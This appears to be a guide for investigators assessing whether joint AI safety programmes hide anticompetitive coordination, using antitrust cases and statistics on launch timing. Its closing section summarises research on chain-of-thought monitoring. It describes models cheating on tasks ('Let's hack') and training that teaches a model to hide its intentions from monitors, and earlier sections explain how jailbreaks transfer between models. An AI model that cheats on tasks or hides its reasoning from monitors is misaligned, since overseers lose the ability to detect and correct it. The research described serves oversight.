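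But a meeting of junior staff is not necessarily harmless. The car makers' unlawful talks about AdBlue tanks, for example, took place at technical meetings. Christopher Leslie, a law professor, argues in *High Prices and Low-Level Conspirators* that senior executives usually start price-fixing cartels but often depend on middle managers and salespeople to run them. These employees exchange price plans, check that the other companies are keeping to the deal and help hide it. Leslie thinks federal courts often overlook their importance.

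Safety researchers would be well placed to check whether the members of an AI cartel were keeping to their agreement. If four developers had secretly agreed to limit how good their models became at writing software, a researcher who regularly tested all four companies' models could report results that showed which company had broken the limit, and might do so without knowing that the limit existed.

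### Measuring participation

An attendance list is more useful if the investigator divides it by role and quarter. The table shows this breakdown for the imaginary programme on hidden instructions, which began in February. Each number is a total of attendances, so a person who went to three meetings counts three times.

| Role | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | 20 | 22 | 21 | 14 |
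| Post-training leads | 0 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Computing planners | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Product managers | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Chief executives | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Share who were product managers or chief executives | 0% | 0% | 3% | 33% |

The research explains some of these changes. Fixing the attack that the members found in May might require changes to post-training. The computing planners joined when the members began testing unreleased models and needed somewhere to run them. The research does not explain why attendances by product managers rose from one to eight. That rise came in the quarter when the agenda first included a joint launch month.

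A count of attendees, like a count of agenda items, leaves out time, so the investigator should check which items each person stayed for. It also helps to know whom the company usually sends to outside meetings, since some companies send a product manager to almost all of them.

Official attendance lists leave out private side meetings, but calendars, phone records and travel bookings can help find them. People who fly to the same city for a meeting will often have dinner together, so a dinner is weak evidence of coordination. A regular call between the four heads of product is more suspicious, particularly if they don't invite the competition lawyer who attends every formal session. The wireless carriers' "leadership council" was an inner group of this kind, although its existence did not prove a conspiracy.

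A participant list made up entirely of researchers can be misleading if a company's head of product reads every report its researchers send back. The investigator should therefore find out who received each report and compare its contents with the minutes. Engineers need to know that a new attack works on their model, but they don't need to know that a rival plans to launch in May to fix the problem. If reports regularly include such plans and product managers reply with further questions, the researchers are passing commercial information between rivals, whether or not they realise it.

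Reports can also reach people they weren't meant for. Many companies now have AI tools that search and summarise internal documents, so a product manager who asks about a competitor might receive notes from a safety meeting. Access logs can show whether this happened.

Staff who move from the joint programme to a product team take their knowledge with them. The investigator should record when they moved and what they had seen, then compare the number of moves with normal turnover. If three of a programme's twelve researchers moved to product teams in a year, and a quarter of the company's other safety researchers did the same, the programme's turnover is normal. It would be more unusual if seven of the twelve moved within a month of testing a rival's unreleased model.

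### The table-saw makers' meeting

Who attended a single meeting was central to *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker Inc* (2015), a ruling by the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states. The case also involved a joint safety venture that a rival called a sham.

Stephen Gass invented a device that detects when a person touches a saw blade, then stops the blade and retracts it, so the user gets a small nick instead of a serious injury. From August 2000, his company, SawStop, offered to license the device to the big table-saw makers for about 8% of a saw's wholesale price. Several were interested, but by the middle of 2002 all the negotiations had failed.

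SawStop sued in 2014, alleging that the manufacturers had secretly agreed in October 2001, during the annual meeting of their trade association, the Power Tool Institute, to shut out its device. The complaint described a separate meeting for table-saw makers and named six attendees and the companies they represented. The man who chaired that meeting also chaired the institute's committee on product liability, a manufacturer's responsibility for injuries its products cause. Another attendee was David Peot, an engineer at Ryobi.

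According to SawStop, the group decided that either all or none of them would adopt the device, and then chose none. They allegedly feared that if one company sold safer saws, people injured by the others' saws could sue more easily. They also allegedly agreed to share information about SawStop only with companies that joined the plan.

The complaint alleged that Ryobi agreed in January 2002 to a licence with royalties starting at 3%, but stopped replying when SawStop asked it to correct a minor ambiguity. It also alleged that Black & Decker offered 1% and wanted SawStop to accept liability for various risks. An engineer may not be able to cancel a licence, so an investigator would want to know who each attendee reported to and who ended the negotiations.

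The trial judge dismissed the whole complaint, but the Fourth Circuit revived the boycott claim against some of the companies by two votes to one. Judges must take a plaintiff's factual claims as true at that stage, and the majority thought SawStop's account of who met, when, where and why made an agreement plausible. The majority also noted allegations that the companies controlled 85% of the market and had agreed not to leave a paper trail.

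The court rejected the claims that relied mainly on association. It dismissed several parent companies because SawStop had made no specific allegations against them. It also rejected two claims about safety standards. SawStop had asked Underwriters Laboratories, a private organisation that sets such standards, to require its kind of device on every table saw, but a panel that included employees of the saw makers rejected the proposal. The judges refused to infer a conspiracy from the employees' seats on the panel or their votes, because companies may openly try to influence a standard.

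In October 2003, several of the manufacturers notified the government of a joint research venture. According to the U.S. Department of Justice notice, the venture's purpose was to develop technology to prevent saw blade injuries. The members planned to share confidential information and license the results to the public for a non-discriminatory fee. SawStop called the venture a "smokescreen" to keep regulators away and said it had produced nothing. The judges treated that label as a conclusion without enough supporting facts. The notice would not have settled the argument, because it named the companies but not the people they would send.

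Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson dissented on the boycott claim. He thought the companies' varied behaviour looked more like separate business decisions, since some had kept negotiating or had offered a licence after the alleged agreement. He feared the ruling would discourage useful contact between companies, and wrote a mock warning label saying that attending a trade association meeting would increase their exposure to lawsuits. He also doubted that 22 participants could keep a secret. Judge James Wynn replied that 21 companies had taken part in the vitamin cartels of the 1990s, some of which lasted for years.

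Wilkinson's worry is serious for AI developers, who may need to meet quickly about a new danger, but the ruling protects them more than his warning suggests. The claims based on ordinary participation in setting standards failed, and the claim that survived concerned a specific secret agreement.

In *Black & Decker (U.S.) Inc. v. SD3, LLC* (2016), the Supreme Court declined to review the decision. SawStop then lost because it had missed the four-year deadline to sue by about seven years. In *SD3 II LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.) Incorporated* (2018), the Fourth Circuit held that the company had known enough to sue by the end of 2003 at the latest, when it read the notice of the joint venture. Gass had told a newspaper in 2004 that the saw makers were colluding, but his company never complained to the Justice Department or the FTC. A company that suspects an AI safety venture of shutting it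 out risks losing its claim if it waits for a whistleblower, because a published notice may help to start the filing period.

No court decided whether the boycott had happened. The evidence by then included a vote, at the 2001 meeting, to pool test data and jointly develop a competing finger-sensing device. The manufacturers said Peot had described a real research venture, while SawStop argued in its *Opposition to Petition for Rehearing* (2015) that the venture was a way to conceal the boycott. Both could be partly right, as in the car makers' case. A court deciding between them would have needed to know whether the people who voted for the research also ended the licence talks.

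### When the same people do safety research and post-training

Many AI developers can't neatly separate their safety staff from the people who make models more capable. Researchers often make a model safer by changing its post-training, and the same person might teach a model both to ignore hidden instructions and to write better code. If that person joins a safety programme with rival companies, their presence is weak evidence that the programme is a pretext, because the company may have nobody else who understands the problem.

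The investigator can ask whether someone with less power over commercial decisions could have done the same job. A developer with eight post-training researchers may have to send its lead, but one with 200 probably has somebody who understands the attack just as well and doesn't choose the methods for the next model. The larger developer may have sent its lead only because the lead was free that day. Doing so isn't illegal, but it weakens any claim that the developer had no choice.

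It also helps to know what each person did at the meetings, which an attendance table doesn't show. One post-training lead might explain why an attack works and leave before the members compare results. Another might say nothing during the technical discussion and take careful notes on everyone's plans for the spring.

A company can reduce the risk with a firewall, a set of rules and technical barriers that keeps rivals' information away from staff who could use it commercially. An ordinary firewall, which restricts who can open a folder or join a meeting, doesn't work well for someone with two jobs, because they can't forget what they learned in one when they do the other. The company has to limit what that person learns or what they decide.

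An independent coordinator running the joint tests could tell a developer's post-training lead that an attack succeeded on the developer's model in 40 of 100 attempts, without revealing rivals' scores or training methods. If the lead has to see a rival's unreleased model to understand the flaw, the developer could keep them out of decisions about its own competing product until the rival's model is public. A small developer may not be able to spare its only post-training lead for that long, so it has a stronger reason to use a coordinator.

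A missing firewall may just reflect inexperience, especially at a young company. It is much harder to excuse if the lawyers proposed one and the head of product rejected it because "we need to know what they're building".

If the company did have a firewall, the investigator should check whether people obeyed it. Suppose the rules let 12 people open a folder of rivals' results, but the access log shows that 31 did. Some of the other 19 may be technicians who maintain the system. But if five are product managers who opened the folder the day before a launch review, the firewall failed where it was most needed. A company that found the problem itself, closed the folder and told the other members deserves more trust than one that did nothing. If the company did nothing, the firewall may even hurt its defence, because the written rule shows that the company knew the information was sensitive.

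Refusals to share information can be good evidence that a firewall worked, but an investigator who searches only for leaks will miss them. If a product manager asks a researcher when a rival will launch and the researcher replies, "You know I can't tell you that", the message supports the company's account better than a written policy does.

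## Comparing joint meetings with product dates

If a product manager learns a rival's launch date at a joint meeting and acts on it, the company's own launch plan will probably change. An investigator can look for this by comparing the dates of joint meetings with the dates when the companies launched products or revised their plans.

### What coordinated timing looks like

Suppose four developers plan to release new models in March, meet in February, and then all release in June. Outsiders see only the June launches and may not realise that anyone waited. The investigator needs the March plans to know there was a delay.

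A withheld feature is even harder to spot, because the product comes out on time. Three developers might each release a coding agent in May without the ability to work unattended overnight, then all switch that ability on in the same week in September. Code history would show when each company finished the feature. If one finished in April and another in late August, the faster company may have agreed to wait for the slower one.

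Sometimes only one company changes its plans. A developer that learns privately that its main rival won't be ready until July may stop hurrying and move its own launch from May to July. It may instead launch early to get ahead, which gives customers the model sooner. The second response looks more like competition, but the rivals have still exchanged competitively sensitive information.

Members can also control release dates without discussing them. If they agree not to release any model that scores above 60 on a test of dangerous abilities until new safeguards exist, the threshold determines who has to wait. The investigator should find out why they chose 60. They may have found that models above that score could help an amateur break into a bank. But if they knew that the leading member's next model would score 65 and everyone else's about 50, the threshold may have been a way to hold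 back the leader.

### Three cases about product timing

Enforcers and a private plaintiff have used evidence about timing against car makers, truck makers and Kodak, but they proved only some of what they alleged.

| Case | Allegation | What the companies admitted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| American car makers, 1969 | They agreed to delay pollution controls | Nothing | Settlement, with no finding that a delay took place |
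| Five European truck makers, 2016 | They coordinated prices and the timing of emission technology | Liability | Settlement, with a formal finding against them |
| Scania, 2017 | It took part in the same cartel | Nothing | Formal finding and a fine |
| Kodak, 1979 | It made flash manufacturers keep new devices secret, and delayed one of them | Nothing | Jury verdict, which an appeals court upheld on liability |

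### The car makers' uniform adoption date

In 1955 the American car makers agreed to share their pollution-control patents and technical data. The government had encouraged them to work together, but in January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1970) describes the charge as a conspiracy to eliminate competition in researching, developing, making and installing pollution controls.

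One allegation concerned a cheap device that feeds unburned fuel from the crankcase, the lower part of the engine, back into the engine instead of letting it escape. The car makers fitted it to all their cars from the 1963 models on. The Justice Department said they could have done so a year earlier but agreed to wait, TIME reported when the case began. The department also accused executives of lying when they said it was technologically impossible to put exhaust controls on all 1966 models. It said the car makers fitted the controls only because companies outside the industry had developed similar ones. The car makers denied wrongdoing, and Chrysler said the charges would discourage the joint work that the government claimed to want.

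The public record of the crankcase device fits both accounts. Commercial Motor's *U.S. Anti-pollution Drive* reported in December 1961 that the trade association's board had agreed to make such devices standard from the following autumn, which looks like joint action to clean the air. But new vehicles in California had carried them for over a year, so the companies already knew how to make them. They may have had an honest reason to wait, since earlier versions clogged with carbon if owners neglected them, and a cautious manufacturer might have wanted more experience in California before fitting them to millions of cars elsewhere.

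An internal policy makes the innocent account harder to accept. *Science, Skullduggery, and Bad Faith*, Ate Up With Motor's highly critical history of the device, reports that a committee of the companies' engineering chiefs privately affirmed the policy in January 1958. It called for "a single announcement and a uniform adoption date" for any smog device the industry decided to use. The companies could have chosen an early date, but none had much reason to hurry because no company could gain customers by being first.

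No court decided whether the companies had delayed anything. A grand jury investigated for 18 months without indicting anyone, although Ate Up With Motor says Justice Department officials had recommended criminal action. The government and the companies then negotiated a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. The companies refused to include any admission of liability.

The State of Washington's *Plaintiffs' Brief in Support of Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1970), from a later lawsuit, reproduces the decree in full. The decree prohibited agreements to delay installing pollution controls or to "otherwise restrain individual decisions as to installation dates". The companies also had to stop exchanging confidential information about applied research, but they could still share basic research, testing methods and the results of tests on advanced prototypes. Enforcers could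 treat an AI programme in much the same way, by letting rivals test together while each sets its own release dates.

The decree also required the companies to get a regulator's written permission before telling it jointly whether they could meet a standard by a particular date. If all the manufacturers jointly say a date is impossible, the regulator has nobody to check the claim with, whereas separate answers may reveal that one of them is nearly ready. The same court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) dropped this rule and the ban on exchanging information, but kept the ban on agreed installation dates and stated that otherwise lawful joint research was allowed.

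States and cities also sued, asking the court to make the companies fit pollution controls to cars they had already sold. Judge Manuel Real (1973), in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, wrote that the companies had agreed to withhold finished devices from the public unless they all consented. He added that the patent-sharing agreement was not illegal in itself.

The plaintiffs had conceded that they did not need to prove any specific delay in this lawsuit. Real therefore assumed that the companies had agreed to a delay, but still dismissed the claims because the purpose of competition law is to restore competition, not to reduce air pollution. His opinion supports the claim that the companies had a joint veto over new devices, but it is poor evidence of how long they used it to delay any device.

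### Truck makers and legal deadlines

European truck makers faced a series of legal limits on exhaust pollution, known as Euro III to Euro VI. The European Commission (2016) found that companies had coordinated when to introduce the technology each standard required. For 14 years they also discussed list price increases and how to pass the cost of the technology on to customers.

According to Out-Law, the law firm Pinsent Masons' news service, the cartel ran from 1997 to 2011. At first, senior managers held meetings, sometimes alongside trade fairs. From 2004, lower-ranking staff at the companies' German subsidiaries managed the cartel by email.

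Daimler, DAF, Iveco, MAN and Volvo/Renault admitted liability and settled. Scania refused, and the European Commission (2017) fined it more than €880 million. The six companies made more than 90% of the medium and heavy trucks sold in Europe, so a customer who wanted a cleaner truck early had almost no other manufacturer to buy from.

Launch dates alone would have been weak evidence of coordination in this case. A legal deadline gives every manufacturer a reason to launch at about the same time, and competition mostly affects whether anyone launches before the deadline. Similarly, if a new law required AI developers to add a safeguard by January 1, four updates in late December would be weak evidence of coordination.

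The truck makers were also in contact so often that almost any launch would have followed some exchange between them. The Commission treated the talks about prices, timing and costs as parts of one cartel, so we cannot tell from its decisions how much the coordination on timing alone harmed customers.

### Kodak and the flash makers

Kodak dominated the American market for simple cameras but did not make flash units. In 1967 the lamp maker Sylvania brought Kodak the magicube, a flash that needed no battery. Kodak insisted, over Sylvania's protests, that both companies keep the details secret. According to Berkey, a smaller camera maker, Kodak insisted on this secrecy until two months before the magicube and Kodak's cameras for it were ready to ship.

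Kodak's magicube cameras went on sale in July 1970. Berkey rushed out a competing camera by October, but early units had defects, and Berkey could not compete properly until late 1971. A jury awarded Berkey $330,000 for sales it lost in 1970, and the court tripled the award.

General Electric (GE) approached Kodak in 1969 with another flash, later called the flipflash. Kodak did not want to introduce two new systems at about the same time. At one point it told GE that even a cosmetic change would do, such as painting "the red base black", because otherwise Kodak would have to invite ideas from other lamp makers. In October 1972 the companies signed a contract that set a target launch date of spring 1975 and barred GE from telling other camera makers about the flash. They launched together in April 1975.

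The most useful fact for an investigator is GE's estimate in early 1971, before the contract, that it could reach full production in two years, which would have been early 1973. The actual launch came about two years after that.

In *Berkey Photo, Inc. v. Eastman Kodak Company* (1979), Judge Irving Kaufman wrote for a federal appeals court in New York that the jury could have found that GE kept the flash off the market for those two years just to suit Kodak, without technical justification. The jury gave a general verdict, so nobody knows whether it accepted every part of this account. The court upheld Kodak's liability for both flash agreements but ordered a new trial on the flipflash damages. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

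Kodak argued that it had spent millions of dollars on the projects and that they had produced popular new products. Kaufman accepted that a company can usually decide when to introduce its own inventions, but he thought an agreement between companies to keep the rewards of innovation to themselves was very different. He still applied the rule of reason, because sometimes only a dominant company has the resources to develop a partner's idea. He suggested that courts consider what each company contributed, whether either would have done similar work without the other, and whether the restrictions were reasonable for the project.

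Unlike Kodak and GE, AI developers compete directly with each other. A closer AI equivalent to the Kodak and GE arrangement might be a chip maker that finishes a faster chip and agrees to hide it until a dominant developer has a model ready to use it. But Kaufman's question about contributions is also useful for a safety programme. If a member supplies no researchers or computing power but has a say in when everyone else may launch, it may have joined for a reason other than research.

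### Counting launches after meetings

The evidence against Kodak included its own words, but an investigator may start with only a list of meetings and a list of launches. A simple count can show whether the lists are worth comparing more closely.

Suppose a programme holds four well-separated meetings a year, and the investigator counts the launches in the 14 days after each one. The four windows cover 56 days, or about 15% of the year. If the three member companies make 15 launches between them that year, about 2.3 (15 × 56/365) should fall in a window by chance.

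If each launch is equally likely to happen on any day and no launch affects another, the probability that exactly k of the 15 fall in a window is C(15, k) × 0.153^k × 0.847^(15−k), where C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k launches out of 15. Adding up these probabilities gives the following chances.

| Launches that fall in a window | Chance if launches are independent |
|---|---|
| 3 or more | 41% |
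| 4 or more | 19% |
| 5 or more | 7% |
| 6 or more | 2% |

Three or four launches would therefore be unremarkable, while six would deserve an explanation. The 2% is the chance of at least six launches if companies launched at random, which real companies don't do. It is not the chance that the companies are innocent.

The investigator should choose the length of the window before looking at the launches. Someone who tries ten independent patterns, each with a 2% chance of appearing by luck, has about an 18% chance of finding at least one. The investigator also needs a fixed rule for what counts as a launch, because a developer may release dozens of small updates in a year, and some will probably come shortly after a meeting by chance.

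A count of launches can also miss the most harmful kind of coordination, a joint delay. If three companies meet in February and postpone their March launches until June, none of those launches falls in the two weeks after the meeting, so the delay could make the companies look more innocent. To look for delays, the investigator should count the days on which the companies changed their launch plans. If they made 30 changes in a year, about 4.6 should fall in those two-week windows by chance.

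### Why launches come close together

The calculation treats the 15 launches as independent, but a developer often responds to a rival's launch with its own. Suppose that whenever one of the three companies launches, the other two follow within days, so the 15 launches come in five bursts of three. The expected number in the windows is still about 2.3, but now only two bursts need to fall in windows to give six launches, and the chance of that is about 17% rather than 2%.

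Launch dates also depend on when chips arrive. If all three developers receive a new generation of chips in the same quarter, they may finish training their next models at about the same time. The programme might also meet then, because it would have new models to test. If this gives each launch a 25% chance of falling in a window, six or more would do so about 15% of the time, even without any bursts.

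A single incident can cause both a meeting and a delay. If criminals use one company's model to break into a hospital, the members may meet that week to discuss the attack, and each may separately postpone a release to check its own model. News about competitors can have a similar effect, and the 2026 talks on slowing AI development may have led some companies to expect rivals to wait.

The safety work may explain the pattern. Developers normally test a model before they release it, so members of a programme that tests unreleased models will tend to meet shortly before launches. The investigator should check who chose each meeting date and when. If the members fixed all four dates in January, they can't have chosen them to suit a launch planned later. If someone called a meeting because a model was nearly finished, the planned launch may have prompted the meeting.

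For a better statistical test, the investigator keeps the real launch dates, including any bursts, and shifts the whole meeting calendar through the year one day at a time. The investigator then counts how many of the 365 positions put at least six launches in the windows. If 60 do, about 16% of the positions look at least as suspicious as the real calendar. This test accounts for companies responding to each other's launches, but not for a cause that affects both meetings and launches, such as a chip delivery.

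Comparing the members with a similar developer outside the programme helps show whether their delays have a shared outside cause. Such a cause becomes more likely if the outsider buys the same chips, reads the same news and delays its model in the same month. The comparison is imperfect because, if the members agree to slow down, the outsider faces less competition and may slow down as well.

### Launch plans from before and after the meeting

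The best evidence of why a company changed its mind is usually a launch plan dated shortly before the meeting and another dated shortly after it. Statistics can't show the reason. In this imaginary example, three developers meet on October 14.

| Company | Launch date in the plan of October 12 | Launch date in the plan of October 19 | Reason for the date, recorded before the meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
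| A | November 5 | February 2 | Model ready |
| B | November 19 | February 2 | Model ready |
| C | February 2 | February 2 | Chips arrive in December |

C kept its original date, which it had chosen for an ordinary reason. A and B gave up a lead of more than two months and moved their launches to the date of C, the slowest company. An investigator who knew only that all three launched on February 2 could not tell which companies had waited.

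If A's plan already showed February 2 on October 12, the meeting could not have caused A's delay, although an earlier phone call might have. The investigator should therefore collect several months of plans, not just the two nearest the meeting. A company that moves its launch every fortnight will often move it after a meeting by coincidence, but coincidence is a less likely explanation if the company had kept the same date since spring.

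Each innocent explanation should leave its own records:

- **A rival's launch.** If A was reacting to C's public announcement, A's staff should have changed the plan after the announcement. If they changed it on Monday and C announced its date on Thursday, the investigator should find out how they knew.
- **Chip supplies.** Delivery notices and computing schedules should show a shortage that A knew about when it changed the plan. The length of the delay should roughly match the time A expected to wait for the chips.
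- **A safety incident.** Test results or a report of the incident should explain the delay, and the company should launch soon after fixing the problem. If the fix took three weeks and the delay lasted thirteen, ten weeks still need an explanation.

A developer's absence from a meeting can also be informative. Suppose B had missed the meeting and kept its November date until it received the minutes on October 18, then moved the date to February the next day. The change would be hard to explain by chips or by news that B already had, so the investigator would want to read those minutes first.

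The investigator should also ask whether each delay made sense for a company acting alone. A developer with a finished model, waiting customers and no known flaw normally wants to launch before its rivals. If it holds the model back anyway, courts may treat the decision as a plus factor, because the delay would probably cost the company money unless its rivals waited too. The delay is weaker evidence when the company has a plausible private reason to wait, such as strong subscription sales for its current model. Kodak similarly wanted to get the most from one flash system before introducing another.

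A change of launch date may be proper even if the meeting caused it. If the joint tests on October 14 showed that A's model would help a stranger empty someone's bank account, A should have postponed its launch, and the programme worked as intended. But that result would not explain why B, whose model passed the same tests, moved its launch to the same day in February.

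## How AI safety work reaches training methods and release plans

A safety programme can come to cover its members' training methods and release plans even if no one from a product team pushes for this. Suppose four developers begin with a shared test of whether their models can break into company networks. The testers find attacks that get past every member's safeguards, so the members exchange attacks and then safeguards. Some attacks still get through, so they exchange methods of training models to behave better. A year later they are discussing which kinds of training everyone should avoid and what a model must pass before release.

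From the agenda log described earlier, an investigator would see that the programme had moved far outside its declared scope, but also that a researcher had proposed each change and had a finding to justify it. To judge such a programme, the investigator has to understand the technical work well enough to ask whether the members could have solved each problem by sharing less.

### Shared tests for dangerous abilities

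A test of hacking ability might give a model 50 practice networks with known weaknesses and count how many it breaks into. The count depends on how hard the testers try. If a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a network on each independent attempt, it has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts (1 − 0.95^20). Two companies with equally dangerous models could therefore report 5% and 64%. A shared test fixes the number of attempts, the instructions and the software the model may use, so that results are comparable. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, writes that joint testing can also find dangers that one company's own staff overlook.

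A joint test can show rivals how good an unreleased model is. It can also show them the test set-up, which may be even more useful to them. Testers often get much better results from a model by improving its instructions or giving it extra software, and many of these techniques would also improve a commercial coding agent.

Each member could instead run the agreed test on its own model and report only whether the model crossed a danger level. Members would then have to trust each other to test properly, so they might prefer to hire an independent tester.

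Members could also test only models already on sale, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of competition enforcers may explain that limit. But testing a model after release is too late to keep a dangerous one off the market, so members have a real safety reason to test earlier.

### Shared attack findings

A commercial model will normally refuse to help a stranger break into a network. Testers look for jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safety training. Because developers train their models in similar ways, a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others. A member that finds one has a good reason to warn the other members before criminals discover it.

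To reproduce an attack that one member reports, the other members need its exact wording and a description of what the model did. They don't usually need to know whose model it was. But reports often contain more than that. For example, if the attack hides instructions in a video, and no member yet sells a model that can process video, the report reveals that a member is about to sell one.

A coordinator could pass on the attack without the company's name, the model's version or the expected date of a fix. Each member would then test the attack on its own models. For the video attack, the coordinator might have to wait until the new feature was public, or warn only members who confirmed that they were building something similar. But waiting would leave the other members exposed, and even a limited warning would reveal the feature.

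Felstead recommends the 2015 US law on cyber threats as a model for AI. That law covers exchanges of a "cyber threat indicator or defensive measure". The wording of a jailbreak fits that description easily, but a rival's plan to sell a video model does not, even if both appear in the same report.

### Shared safeguards

An attack report shows a company that it has a problem but may not help the company fix it. If one member has a filter that stops the attack, sharing the filter is the quickest way to protect every member's customers.

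A typical filter is a small AI model that scores each request and answer by how dangerous it looks. The developer chooses the score above which the filter blocks a request or answer. Suppose a developer receives a million requests a day, and 100 of them are for help with a real break-in. The table shows what the same filter might do at two cutoff scores.

| Setting | Dangerous requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
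|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95 of 100 | 10,000 |
| Loose | 80 of 100 | 1,000 |

The 10,000 harmless requests might include many from security staff testing their own employers' networks, who could switch to a competitor if refused. The setting is therefore a commercial decision as well as a safety decision, and a company's choice shows how much business it will give up to stop an attack.

Members who share the filter but choose their own settings can still compete. The European car makers similarly shared AdBlue dosing software, and each configured it for its own cars. If the members all promise to use the strict setting, none of them can win back the security staff with a more accurate filter and a better-judged setting. An agreed minimum would let members choose stricter settings but not looser ones.

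Filters also cost money to run, so developers discussing safeguards can end up discussing prices. Felstead describes two developers that agree not to sell their safest models below a certain price, so that both can afford safety research. He warns that a court might treat this as ordinary price fixing, however good their intentions.

The members can avoid most of these problems by publishing the filter and letting each company decide how to use it. Researchers at Meta did this in 2025 with LlamaFirewall, a set of safeguards for AI agents. Publication also lets developers outside the programme protect their customers, although it gives attackers a copy to test their methods on.

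### Shared safety training methods

An attacker who gets past a filter can get harmful help from the model unless the model itself refuses. Filters on requests also do little to stop an AI agent from doing something harmful while carrying out an innocent instruction. Researchers therefore want to change how the model behaves, which means changing its post-training.

Sharing becomes much harder to interpret at this point, because the training that makes a model safer also makes it more useful.

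One common training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People look at two answers to the same request and choose the better one. The developer uses thousands of these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers. In the usual version, if answers A and B score r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that a person will prefer A is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a 2-point lead for A gives about 88%. The main model then writes many answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. In a cheaper variation, another AI model compares the answers using written principles.

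People comparing a model's answers don't usually separate safety from usefulness. They may prefer a clear explanation of how to repair a network over a confusing one, and a refusal over an answer that helps somebody attack a hospital. If the same reward model learns from both choices, one round of training can teach the main model both to write better explanations and to refuse dangerous requests.

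Safety training methods can bring very large commercial gains. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model they had trained with human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The smaller model was also more truthful and produced less abusive text. A developer that learned this method from a rival would have gained a much better product as well as a safety method.

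Three things that a member might share have this double use.

| What the member shares | Use for safety | Commercial value |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe, the order and settings of the training steps | Lets others reproduce a safer model | Can save months of failed experiments |
| Reward model | Scores answers for harmfulness | Contains costly human judgements about what makes a good answer |
| Data mixture, the share of each kind of training example | Shows how much safety data is enough | Reveals which skills the company is working on |

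Suppose a member's training data is 60% code, 35% ordinary conversation and 5% examples of how to refuse dangerous requests. The other members are supposed to be interested in the 5%, but they would also learn from the 60% that the company is preparing a strong coding model. A researcher could still honestly ask for the whole mixture, because the same refusal examples might work well in one mixture and make a model refuse harmless requests in another.

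The evidence an investigator would normally rely on can be consistent with both genuine safety work and a pretext for coordination. The message "Send us the full recipe, we can't reproduce your refusal results" might come from a careful safety researcher or from a competitor who wants the recipe. In both cases, the post-training lead may be the right person to receive the recipe. If the receiving developer's next model writes better code, the improvement could be a side effect of the safety work or the reason for the exchange.

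Even the claim that a method makes a model safer with less loss of performance is ambiguous. Researchers call this loss the "alignment tax". According to a passage quoted in a LessWrong discussion of *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, any such loss may discourage developers from adopting safer methods. Sharing a way to avoid the loss would help safer methods spread, but the same technique is valuable to anyone selling a model.

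Felstead groups alignment methods (ways of making a model behave as its developer intends) with evaluation metrics and best practices. He argues that sharing them would spread good techniques quickly and stop companies from repeating each other's work. That is a good safety argument, but the category is too broad for an investigator, because a training method may go straight into a product while a way of scoring tests has limited value outside testing.

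The distinction could also affect damages. Members who shared a whole training recipe when a small part would have been enough might lose the protection of the National Cooperative Research and Production Act for that exchange, because their joint work did not reasonably require all of it.

Experiment logs can help identify which parts of a training recipe need to be shared for safety, because researchers often remove one component at a time to see what it contributes. If a member's experiments showed that two of its six training steps made the model refuse dangerous requests, and it gave its rivals all six, there should be an explanation for why it shared the other four.

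The recipients' logs may be even more useful. A researcher who receives a safety method should want to know whether it makes the model safer. If a company ran 40 experiments with the new recipe and measured coding ability in all of them but dangerous behaviour in none, it probably wanted the recipe for a purpose other than safety. Measuring both would be normal, because a method that made the model safer by having it refuse every request would also make it useless.

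The members could also demonstrate their methods on a model that nobody sells. Felstead already lists joint development of models for safety testing as a possible collaboration, and such a model could also be used for training experiments. Each company would see whether a method worked without seeing how its rivals trained their products. But a method may work on a small test model and fail on a large commercial one. A company that had tried this narrower exchange and recorded its failure would have a much better reason to ask for more information.

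### Common limits on how models are trained

Safety training can also hide a problem instead of fixing it. Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor, usually another AI model, can read this reasoning and flag any plan to do something wrong. Models have written things like "Let's hack" before cheating on a task.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that monitoring a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is a valuable way to oversee AI and that developers could easily lose it. More than 40 people wrote the paper, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It explains that when reasoning is sufficiently long, models with the usual design have to write some of it down, because they use the text as working memory. The text is mostly readable because the models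 learned from human writing. But a model may do other reasoning that it never writes down, so a harmless-looking chain of thought does not prove that the model is safe.

Training can make the model's reasoning less reliable. Rewarding only correct results does not directly train the model to make its reasoning look good. Penalising suspicious thoughts as well may teach it to leave them out and carry on cheating. Light training of this kind can make a model both more capable and better behaved, but too much teaches it to hide its intentions.

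Korbak and colleagues describe several less obvious risks. Rewarding short reasoning, which costs less to run, may encourage a model to skip steps that a monitor needs to see. Long training that rewards only results may let the model's written reasoning drift from ordinary English. Some experimental models do much of their reasoning in internal numbers, which people can't read, and might not need to write any of it down.

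The paper recommends that developers measure how well a monitor can follow their models' reasoning, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. A developer might return to an earlier version of a model if the newer version's reasoning is harder to follow, or accept slightly less readable reasoning in exchange for a large improvement in behaviour. The paper proposes no commitments between developers, and it states that its authors speak for themselves and not necessarily for their employers.

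The paper even warns against firm commitments to preserve written reasoning in its current form, because directly training a model's reasoning might make it much safer. The older passage in the LessWrong discussion argues for such training because it rewards a process people have approved instead of relying on the result. Rivals who banned this training could therefore be giving up a safety method as well as a commercial one.

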